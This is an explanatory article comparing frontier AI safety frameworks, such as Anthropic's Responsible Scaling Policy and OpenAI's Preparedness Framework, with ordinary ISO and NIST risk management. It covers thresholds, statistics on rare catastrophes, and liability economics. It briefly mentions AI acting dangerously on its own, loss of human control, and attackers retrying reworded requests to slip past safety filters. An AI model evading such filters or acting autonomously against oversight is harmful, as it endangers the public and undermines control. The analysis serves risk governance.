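# Frontier AI frameworks: an extra layer of scrutiny for the most severe AI risks

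## What is a frontier AI framework, and how does it relate to ordinary risk management?

A frontier AI framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, test for and limit the gravest risks from its frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most advanced level of their time. It covers a few dangers that could kill many people or do enormous economic damage, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

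Like banks and hospitals, these companies also manage ordinary risks. They protect customer data, fix faulty products and set rules for how customers may use their models. A frontier framework adds to that work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, calls it "an additional layer of scrutiny" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

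### The general process

The lower layer, ordinary risk management, is the older of the two, and its usual reference is the standard ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, wrote these guidelines for any type of risk in any kind of organisation. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers good surprises as well as bad ones, and commercial aims as well as human safety. A company can compare its own practice with the standard but cannot be certified against it, because ISO offers it only as guidance.

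An everyday case shows the steps. Suppose an AI developer supplies an online shop with a chat assistant that looks up orders, and the assistant might tell one customer another customer's home address. (The figures that follow are hypothetical.)

The developer begins by setting the scope, the context and the risk criteria. The scope is this assistant in this shop. The context includes privacy law and any promises the shop has made to its customers. Risk criteria are what an organisation uses to judge how serious a risk is and whether to accept it. The developer sets a limit of five wrong disclosures a month. A stricter company might set the limit at zero, though no test could confirm that the assistant would meet it.

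Next comes risk assessment, which ISO divides into identification, analysis and evaluation. To identify the risk, staff work out how a disclosure could happen: the assistant confuses two order numbers, say, or a customer pretends to be somebody else. To analyse it, they estimate how much harm a disclosure would do and how often one would occur. They run 10,000 simulated conversations and find 3 disclosures. The shop has 200,000 conversations a month, so they expect

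200,000 × 3 ÷ 10,000 = 60 disclosures a month.

To evaluate the risk, they compare the 60 with the limit of 5 and conclude that they have to act. The standards use "evaluation" only in this narrow sense. AI developers use the same word for a test of what a model can do, which can be called a "capability evaluation" to avoid confusion.

The developer then treats the risk by changing the assistant so that it can open only the logged-in customer's orders. ISO calls any such measure a control and warns that controls do not always work as intended, so the staff test again. This time they find 1 disclosure in 100,000 conversations, or about 2 a month. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment, and it is within the limit. The developer accepts it, records why, and keeps monitoring by counting complaints and repeating the test whenever the model changes. Throughout, it consults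 the people the risk affects, here the shop and its customers.

The method suits this problem well. Leaks are common enough to count in a test, and mild enough that the company can apologise, fix the fault and carry on. A biological attack is too rare to count this way and too severe to put right afterwards, which is one reason developers added a second layer.

### Standards written for AI

ISO 31000 contains nothing specific to AI, and three later documents fill that gap. ISO wrote two of them with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets electrical and electronic standards. One of these, ISO/IEC 23894, applies ISO 31000 to AI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025). It keeps the same steps and explains how to carry them out when the source of risk is an AI system. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI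 risk continuously, places this guidance within an organisation's existing risk processes.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes ISO/IEC 23894, which offers guidelines for managing AI risk, from ISO/IEC 42001, which concerns an organisation's management system for AI, meaning its standing policies, responsibilities and reviews. In the shop example, ISO/IEC 23894 would help staff think of ways a language model in particular might leak an address, while ISO/IEC 42001 would help ensure that somebody has the job of repeating the test next year.

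The third document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. Of its four functions, "govern" covers policies and responsibilities across the whole organisation. "Map" means finding out where people will use a system and what could go wrong there, "measure" means collecting evidence about those risks, and "manage" means acting on them. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) also lists the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI that NIST adopted, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. In July 2024 NIST added a companion for generative AI with twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions.

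This process is deliberately broad enough to cover an address leak, a biased hiring tool and an unreliable medical chatbot. Safety standards are narrower. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the writers of such standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes its structure from ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 but prefers Guide 51 for content, on the grounds that protecting human life is the main objective with frontier AI. Frontier frameworks likewise concern harm to the public, not business risks such as a developer missing a sales target.

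### The parts of a frontier framework

Each company's framework is different, but most share a basic structure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes that structure in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

A frontier AI framework starts with a short list of severe risks. Most developers include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act dangerously on their own. For each risk, the developer works out a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to the harm and through whose actions.

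The developer uses the threat model to derive a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would let an AI model enable severe harm if nobody added further safeguards. Companies usually describe the threshold in words, often well before any model has the ability. They then use capability evaluations to assess how close a given model is to the threshold.

A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards. Some limit how people can use the model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and restricting who has access. Others protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that give it its abilities, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any filters.

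The last component is a set of rules for holding a model back. The Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds that work in sequence: a capability threshold, then a residual-risk threshold, which is the standard the model must meet, with its safeguards in place, before the company releases it or trains it further. The result is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated protective step if a stated capability appears. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives the example that if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy such weapons, the developer will strengthen security, control deployment and monitor use in real time.

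The frameworks differ most in their rules for when to withhold a model or stop developing it. According to the summary in Bengio and colleagues' report, Meta would not release a model it rates as high risk and would stop developing one it rates as critical. If a model passed Amazon's threshold, Amazon would not deploy it publicly until it had suitable safeguards. Anthropic at first promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, which now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

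### Two risks side by side

Suppose the model behind the shop assistant is a frontier model that also knows a great deal of biology. Its developer now has to manage both the address leak and the risk that the model helps someone with a biological weapon. The table compares these two risks. Its right-hand column follows OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two capability thresholds for biology, High and Critical.

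| Step | The assistant leaks a customer's address | The model helps somebody to make a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | At most five disclosures a month | High: the model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat |
| Identification | Staff list the faults that could cause a leak | Staff and outside experts develop a threat model, which a senior safety group approves |
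| Analysis | Staff count leaks in simulated conversations | Staff run capability evaluations during development and before release |
| Evaluation | Staff compare the monthly estimate with the limit | The safety group judges whether the model has reached a threshold, and whether the safeguards are enough |
| Treatment | The developer narrows the assistant's access to records | The developer adds misuse safeguards and tighter security, each to a set standard |
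| If treatment falls short | The developer switches off order look-up and keeps the model | The developer does not release the model; at Critical, it halts development |

The right-hand column follows the same order of work as ISO 31000. But the weapon risk also goes through the lower layer, so the developer does some of the work twice. A general usage policy can forbid weapons work along with fraud and harassment, and a company can close the accounts of people who break any of those rules. Security is the clearest example of this overlap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, describes a general information security and privacy programme, aligned with ISO 27001 and related standards, that protects both customer data and model weights. The Preparedness Framework adds stricter security controls for any model that reaches High.

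The frontier framework does not cover the leak, because even a very large one would fall far short of what OpenAI counts as severe harm: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

Some of the work on the weapon risk was not part of the ordinary process, at least as it ran for the shop. The developer describes a dangerous ability in advance and then looks for it, with testers trying to draw out the most the model can do. The shop's supplier acted on a measured failure rate, whereas OpenAI writes in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. OpenAI also does not treat a good result as conclusive, because it regards a single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

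The consequences of the decision also differ. If the shop cannot fix the address leak, it loses one feature, whereas if OpenAI cannot make a High model safe enough, it withholds the whole model, including every harmless use. The Critical level covers, among other things, models that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it has not yet written into the framework.

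Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a similar threshold. Its first threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. For these models, Anthropic plans to combine filters for dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and extra security. Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its own standard but cannot guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt.

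### An addition to other policies

Companies present these documents as additions to ordinary risk management. Anthropic writes that its policy is "only one part of our overall approach to safety" and that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important. It addresses other concerns through its Usage Policy, which governs what customers may do with its models, and through its research on societal impacts. It also prefers to keep the policy focused on a few central measures, and it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go further or differ.

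OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote. Its "safety stack" covers a broad range of risks, many of them below the bar for severe harm, and OpenAI set that bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Microsoft's framework lets a model rated low or medium risk go ahead under the company's ordinary Responsible AI programme, and only a high or critical rating brings further review.

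A risk can also move from one layer to the other. The first version of OpenAI's framework had a threshold for persuasion, the ability to talk people into almost anything. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 because, in its view, persuasion did not meet the definition of severe harm, and left the risk to other measures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that reasoning unconvincing and argued that the need for a wider response from society did not remove OpenAI's own responsibility. The risk returned in 2026 as harmful manipulation, a category in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. Even there, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI now keeps both documents, and OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of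 its approach to the most serious risks.

For a few developers, the two layers are hard to tell apart. Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, rates the likelihood and severity of harm in context, much as an ordinary risk manager would. Its risks include insecure code and illegal discrimination. The chip maker NVIDIA scores models from one to five and asks for more senior approval as the score rises. The risks it lists include cyberattacks, weapons and unlawful discrimination at scale.

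This shows how companies intend the layers to fit together, but how they fit in daily work is much less clear. Bengio and colleagues identify a gap in the evidence: outsiders cannot tell how far companies are integrating these frameworks into their broader risk management. For example, an outsider can read that a usage policy and a frontier framework both forbid weapons work, but cannot easily find out whether the same team enforces both, or which one prevails when they conflict.

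### From the first policies to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of capability and the protections each would require, called AI Safety Levels. METR, which OpenAI credits with proposing responsible scaling policies, published an introduction to the idea the same month. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year.

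Before May 2024, only a few companies had frontier AI frameworks. That month, sixteen developers signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in South Korea. They agreed to publish frameworks for their most capable models by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to manage risk throughout development and deployment. Four more developers joined later.

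By March 2025, twelve of those twenty companies had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. Of the other two, Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices, and IBM had summarised its existing AI governance. IBM had in effect described its ordinary risk management, when the commitments called for an extra layer on top of it, and METR did not count the summary as a framework.

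In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that had published or updated a frontier AI framework during 2025. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had already given twelve as a minimum, after the total more than doubled in a year. The number may be higher now, since California has begun to require large developers to publish such documents.

Companies have been revising their existing frameworks faster than new ones have appeared. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* noted fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by that month, five of them since February. By contrast, the risk management standard ISO 31000 has not changed since 2018, though ISO has now marked it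 for revision.

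## Why might ordinary risk management fall short for the most severe AI risks?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote in its June 2025 report that conventional risk management "may not be adequate" for some AI risks. All its members had published frontier frameworks by then, so the Forum was giving reasons for something they were already doing. The report names several difficulties but does not show an ordinary method failing. Support for the claim has to come largely from statistics, the economics of accidents and the experience of other industries.

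The Forum describes five challenges that set frontier AI apart. A frontier model has no single use, and its dangerous abilities are closely related to its valuable ones. Developers have to plan for systems more capable than today's, and they have little data for estimating risk. They also have to guard against people who cause harm on purpose, whereas an aircraft maker worries mainly about accidental failures.

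The Forum also argues that sorting risks by severity lets a company put the most effort where the most is at stake, which would be useful even if ordinary methods worked perfectly. Nuclear energy, finance and national security all separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, reserves its "catastrophic" class for events that kill more than 1,000 people or cost tens of billions of pounds. This argument is a good reason to give severe risks more attention, but not necessarily to use a different method.

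### A clean record proves little

The developer of the shop assistant could count leaks to get a base rate, or how often something has happened so far. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the count is zero, which is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Suppose each deployment of a model carries the same small chance *p* of a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* deployments safely is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find an upper limit for *p*, statisticians usually look for the value at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

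(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. After 1,000 safe deployments, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. With 95% confidence, then, the developer can say only that catastrophes happen in no more than about one deployment in 330. To bring the limit down to one in a million, it would need three million safe deployments.

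Drug researchers face the same problem when a trial turns up no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing the harms of medical treatments, warns that researchers cannot conclude from zero cases that the drug does not cause it. But *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can also make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. When the rule gives an upper limit of 0.3%, the true rate could be far lower.

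Even the limit may be too optimistic for AI, because the rule holds only if all trials are alike, and developers keep releasing more capable models. A thousand safe deployments of models that could not help with a biological weapon would provide very little evidence about the first model that could.

A developer may also fail to think of a possible catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many frontier AI risks are "not only unobserved but unanticipated", so analysts cannot list the events whose probabilities they would estimate. It proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate their probabilities and costs. But the underwriters would have little evidence for their estimates. According to EconoFact, insurers often lack confidence in covering large AI losses, partly because they have no reliable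 data on past incidents.

Still, some steps in an unprecedented catastrophe may have a track record. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes work that splits an attack into steps, estimates how each step goes without AI, and uses test results to estimate how much a model would help. Researchers have applied this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. Criminals send phishing emails and write malware every day, so some of the figures needed for these estimates exist. There is no relevant history, however, for a loss of human control over an AI system. Without base rates, risk managers cannot estimate any of these risks by simply counting past events, but they can estimate some of them step by step. For the others, experts can still offer a judgement.

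### Grids that hide extreme outcomes

Many companies rank their risks on a grid called a risk matrix or heat map. Staff score each risk for likelihood and severity, usually from 1 to 5, and deal first with those with the highest combined scores. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024), a catalogue of methods for general-purpose AI, gives a sample scale in which the lowest likelihood score covers anything under 1% and the top severity score starts at one death or $10 million in damage.

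Two hypothetical risks show what can go wrong on such a scale.

| | Likelier, smaller loss | Rare, extreme loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 10% | 0.01% |
| Loss if it happens | $10 million | $100 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $10 million |
| Likelihood score | 2 or more | 1 |
| Severity score | 5 | 5 |
| Combined score | 10 or more | 5 |

The extreme loss has ten times the expected cost but at most half the score, for two reasons. The top severity class has no ceiling, so losses of $10 million and $100 billion count as equally bad. The bottom likelihood class is so wide that a 0.9% chance scores the same as a 0.01% chance.

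Official guidance has the same weakness. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, written for information systems, includes a sample grid that rates a very unlikely event with a very high impact as "Low", the same as an unlikely event with a limited impact. For accidents and natural events, the guide puts everything rarer than once in ten years into a single class. NIST does caution that such ratings may be very coarse and suggests further questions for ranking risks with the same rating.

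In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the standard critique of grids that rate risks by frequency and severity, Cox (2008) observed that little rigorous research had checked whether these grids improve decisions. Cox also showed that a grid can do worse than guesswork when severe harms are rarer than mild ones, as they often are. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, each axis has a "low" and a "high" half, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A mild harm with severity 0.1 then has frequency 0.65, and multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.065. A harm with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35 and a risk of 0.14. But the grid rates the mild harm "medium", because its frequency is in the high half, and the other harm "low", even though the second risk is larger. The same fault can also make the grid rate some rare, severe harms too high.

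In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) applied a risk matrix to real Canadian data on twelve infections that donated blood can carry. The "low" class contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix did not put any of the real infections in the wrong order. Misrankings appeared only when the researchers added invented data points. They recommended keeping the method as long as people use it to inform decisions rather than determine them.

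Their grid had an advantage over the sample AI scale because its severity scores rose in tenfold steps, and an infection such as HIV counted as 10,000 times worse than the mildest ones. An AI developer could do the same by adding severity classes for a thousand deaths and a million. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) suggests another fix, giving consequence more weight than likelihood. Even the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a matrix as a way to express severe risks, according to *Open Problems*. A badly designed grid can obscure a catastrophic risk, but a company can fix the grid without writing a frontier framework.

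### Losses that fall on other people

ISO 31000 ties risk to an organisation's objectives, so a company that follows it will count harm to the public only to the extent that preventing that harm is one of its objectives. A company can choose to make it one, and NIST lists injury, loss of life and damage to national security among the impacts an organisation should consider. But a company may have too little reason to act on such harms, because it would not pay for all of them.

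Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, made this argument about accidents in general. Someone is "judgment proof" if they cannot pay in full what a court orders. A person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since either takes all they have. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

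In the model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, *L* is the harm and *y* is the company's assets. Society does best when the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, is as small as possible. Under strict liability, a company must pay for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. But it can lose only what it owns. If *y* is smaller than *L*, a company that cares only about its average financial result will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, and so spend too little on care.

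Take a hypothetical AI developer with assets of $100 billion, whose model has a 0.2% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. A safeguard costing $150 million a year would halve that chance. For the public, the safeguard is a bargain:

0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion of expected harm avoided each year.

For the company, it loses money:

0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million of expected liability avoided each year.

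A purely financial calculation would lead the company to do without it.

Shavell shows that the legal rule matters. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take proper care. If courts treat this safeguard as proper care, a developer without it faces an expected liability of 0.2% × $100 billion, or $200 million a year. The safeguard costs $150 million and removes that liability, so the developer buys it. The incentive would fail again if the developer's assets fell below $75 billion. The incentive also depends on courts being able to say what proper care is, which is hard when the safeguards are new.

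Insurance can help too, but a company has less reason to buy it when part of the premium covers losses it would never have to pay. Cover may also make a company less careful if the insurer can't check how careful it is. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examined laws that require companies to hold a minimum level of assets or insurance before they take up a dangerous activity. Such laws can improve incentives, but they may also keep out companies that ought to be allowed to operate but lack the money.

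Some evidence suggests that AI companies are in the position Shavell described. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. One person said the figure was too high, and everyone agreed that the cover fell far short of the copyright and other claims the company might face. It would pay at most a thousandth of the cost of a $300 billion catastrophe, which OpenAI would count as severe.

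When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also told investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

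Anthropic's IPO filing lists such disasters as costs to the company. Anthropic warns that safety measures might not keep up with its models and that this "could adversely affect our business" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objected that the filing leaves out the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else, and called for a separate statement of risks to the public. The objection describes the filing fairly but is weak evidence about how Anthropic manages risk, because a prospectus exists to tell investors what they could lose.

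Shavell's model also leaves out motives other than money. Executives do not want to cause a disaster, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose charter requires it to balance shareholders' interests with the public's. But these motives can strengthen ordinary risk management as easily as they can strengthen a frontier framework. The cap on losses also weakens the incentive to follow either one. If the argument is right, it supports liability rules, insurance requirements and outside regulation more strongly than a second policy written by the same company.

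### When the first accident is too late

Ordinary risk management depends on learning from mistakes. The shop's supplier can tolerate this because each leak is small, but when mistakes are larger, people can be seriously harmed before anyone learns from them, as happened with blood transfusion. Vatanpour and colleagues recount that the concerted effort to estimate how often donated blood was contaminated followed the spread of HIV and hepatitis C through transfusions. Blood services now have good figures and far safer blood, but the knowledge came too late for the people already infected.

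A single AI catastrophe might do more damage than a company or a country could recover from. The Frontier Model Forum writes that the severe risks could cause instantaneous or irreversible harm, and that developers typically have too little warning to react. For example, a developer cannot undo the theft of a model's weights, because it has no way to recall the copies. Similarly, an engineered disease could keep spreading after the model was switched off.

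The claim about warnings may not hold for every risk on the list. Small cyberattacks happen all the time, and a developer can study them before a large one succeeds. Developers can also learn from blocked requests and failed attempts at misuse. Part of the problem is that nobody collects this information well. *Open Problems* notes that the public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and are hard to combine, whereas mature industries have better-established reporting. More thorough reporting would help with risks that build up gradually, but it would do little about a harm that arrives all at once, where the developer has to act on a forecast.

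### No single intended use

Safety standards usually require engineers to define a product's intended use, likely users and operating conditions, and then look for ways it could hurt someone. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts nuclear power, which has a clearly defined use, with a frontier model, which might draft a contract, write software and answer questions about viruses.

A developer also cannot see everywhere its model is used. Other companies adapt it, connect it to tools and build it into their own products. The standards assign separate duties to the producer, the provider and the customer, but with frontier AI these roles often overlap. Risks can then go unexamined where two companies' systems connect, because each company assumes the other has checked them.

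Ordinary risk management already asks organisations to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. *Open Problems*, which sorts the difficulties of frontier AI by cause, observes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. It treats this as a failure to apply the existing approach, but it classes the problem of drawing boundaries around a model that many companies reuse as a challenge to traditional risk management itself.

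Useful and dangerous abilities also overlap, which makes the dangerous ones harder to remove. The supplier fixed the shop assistant by taking away access it did not need. A developer cannot so easily remove knowledge of biology from a model that people use for medical research, because the abilities that speed up drug discovery could also help someone make a weapon. Every restriction makes the model less useful to legitimate users, and the developer has to decide how much of that loss to accept. The usual tool for such decisions is cost-benefit analysis, which *Open Problems* describes as a poor fit when uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to value.

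AI models have many possible uses, so frontier frameworks work backwards from a short list of harms. This makes the task manageable, but it misses any danger that is not on the list.

### People who look for weaknesses

An attacker can study a safety system and choose when to strike, unlike a worn valve that simply fails. The Frontier Model Forum writes that frontier frameworks focus more on deliberate misuse than is common in other sectors, and it gives aviation as an example of an industry concerned mainly with unintentional failures.

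The difference affects how developers should read a test result. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests. If one person asks once, the chance of a dangerous answer is 1%. An attacker who tries 300 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of success, will get through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

In practice, attackers learn from each refusal, which improves their odds, but the developer may also notice the attempts and close the account, which lowers those odds. The 99% figure includes neither effect.

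However, security specialists have long dealt with attackers who adapt. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for adversaries changing their methods or targets to get around a safeguard. Its guide scores attackers on their capability, their intent and how precisely they choose their targets. A company whose ordinary process includes competent security work will plan for attackers to adapt rather than treat an attack like an equipment failure.

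The guide allows an organisation to drop a threat from its analysis if it has identified no adversary with the necessary capability. That is sensible for a fixed system facing known attackers, but it would be dangerous for a frontier model, which might enable people to carry out attacks they could not have carried out last year. The developer therefore needs to ask who would become dangerous with the model's help, which is the purpose of a threat model in a frontier framework.

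### The objection from aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear power also face rare disasters, complex systems and irreversible accidents, and they manage these with methods that are decades old. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that the same methods can work for frontier AI, and criticise AI companies for largely ignoring them.

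The central technique is probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers draw a fault tree, which starts from a disaster and works back through the failures that could produce it. They combine it with an event tree, which starts from a single failure and follows its possible consequences. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a reactor overheats only if its main cooling pump and its backup both fail. The main pump fails once in 100 years, and the backup fails on one occasion in 1,000 when the plant needs it. If the two failures are independent, the expected rate of overheating is

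1/100 × 1/1,000 = once in 100,000 years.

Engineers derive that figure from pump records because reactors overheat too rarely for anyone to measure it directly. Similarly, no airline could wait for enough crashes to confirm that its planes meet the US aviation limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

On this view, a frontier framework should be the part of risk management that deals with catastrophes, and the Forum's argument succeeds only against the broad policies that companies use for problems like leaked addresses and biased hiring tools, not against risk management as a discipline. The Forum accepts some of this, since it writes that frontier frameworks draw on practice in nuclear energy and aviation.

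The objection refutes the argument from risk grids, because a company that dismisses a catastrophe after marking it as rare on a grid has chosen a poor tool when better ones exist. It also refutes much of the argument from irreversibility, because engineers use fault trees to find dangerous combinations of failures before they happen.

The lack of data remains a problem, though a smaller one. A fault tree needs a figure for each component, and nuclear engineers often have long records of component failures, while AI developers rely on expert opinion. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys backed by measurements. Experts might say, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. This gives developers a number they can use and others can challenge, but the number still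 rests on judgement. *Open Problems* describes the limits of such expert estimates for frontier AI as underexplored.

Adaptive attackers also make it harder to combine failure probabilities. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the two pumps is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Two safety filters may each miss one dangerous request in 100, but if the same trick defeats both, the pair will do little better than one. Security practice can find such shared weaknesses, but it cannot give a developer a failure rate as stable as the one an engineer has for a pump.

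Breadth of use also remains a problem despite the objection. Engineers can draw a fault tree for any disaster they can name, and a power plant can cause one in only a limited number of ways. Developers of a general-purpose model can analyse the disasters they have thought of, but new abilities and uses keep making others possible. Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended testing, in which experts explore a model without a fixed list of dangers. This reduces the problem but does not remove it.

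The argument about limited losses still holds, and aviation supports it. Campos and colleagues point out that the Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures in American aviation. A frontier framework uses some of aviation's methods but lets the developer choose its own thresholds, even though other people would bear most of the loss if it chose badly.

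## Which risks get the extra scrutiny?

Before a developer can set thresholds, it has to decide which risks its frontier framework will cover. A covered risk can lead the developer to withhold a model or stop training it, while it handles all other risks under its ordinary policies. OpenAI and Meta have each published their criteria for choosing these risks, and the Frontier Model Forum has described similar ones.

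### Criteria for inclusion

The Forum considers frontier frameworks most useful for risks with four features:

- Heightened marginal risk: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible.
- Severity and scale: the harm could affect many people or do very large economic damage.
- Credibility: there is a believable route from the model to extreme harm.
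- Velocity and irreversibility: the harm could be immediate or impossible to undo, so the developer may have no time to react.

The Forum writes that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely, and that some unlikely scenarios belong in a framework because they would be so destructive. This avoids a problem with risk grids, which can rank a catastrophic risk too low because it is unlikely. But it also leaves a lot to judgement, since developers have little evidence about these routes to harm and, as the Forum acknowledges, could become "overly speculative".

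Meta (2025) published its criteria for extra scrutiny in February of that year. An outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Two months later, OpenAI adopted a version of these criteria, crediting Meta, and added that the risk must be measurable. Meta had no separate test for measurability, but it did require at least one scenario that its staff could simulate.

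A risk is "net new" if the same people could not cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline. An old kind of harm can still count as new. Well-resourced states could already make chemical weapons, for instance, but a model that let unskilled people make them would create a new risk.

The table applies OpenAI's five tests to two risks. The cyberattack column draws on OpenAI's account of the threat, and the hiring tool is a hypothetical example.

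| Test | A model automates cyberattacks | A model screens job applicants unfairly |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: frontier AI could lead to severe harm by an identifiable route | Yes: it finds unknown flaws in industrial or military systems and exploits them | Doubtful: the route to unfair rejections is clear, but the route to mass harm is not |
| Measurable: capability evaluations can track the potential for that harm | Yes: testers can set it to attack protected systems built for the purpose | Partly: testers can submit matched applications, which measures bias but not severe harm |
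| Severe: thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Yes, if it disables several essential services | No: applicants lose jobs and income |
| Net new: not possible with earlier tools | Yes: skilled teams could do this before, but not cheaply and on a large scale | No: managers and older software also rejected people unfairly |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: felt at once, or beyond repair | Yes: the damage begins when the services stop | No: the employer can fix the tool and reconsider the applicants |

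A risk has to pass all five tests, so the hiring tool stays with ordinary risk management, however many people it treats unfairly.

When OpenAI published the criteria in April 2025, it reported that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe cybersecurity risks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find and exploit new security flaws in many well-defended systems without a human directing it at each stage. In this case, at least, the criteria identified a dangerous ability well before a model had it.

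### How bad is "severe"?

Governments and developers set very different thresholds for the most severe harms. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, has one of the lowest, and it counts only harm from a single incident.

| Definition | People harmed | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
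| "Catastrophic" event in the UK National Risk Register, as the Forum reports it | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds |
| "Severe harm" for OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
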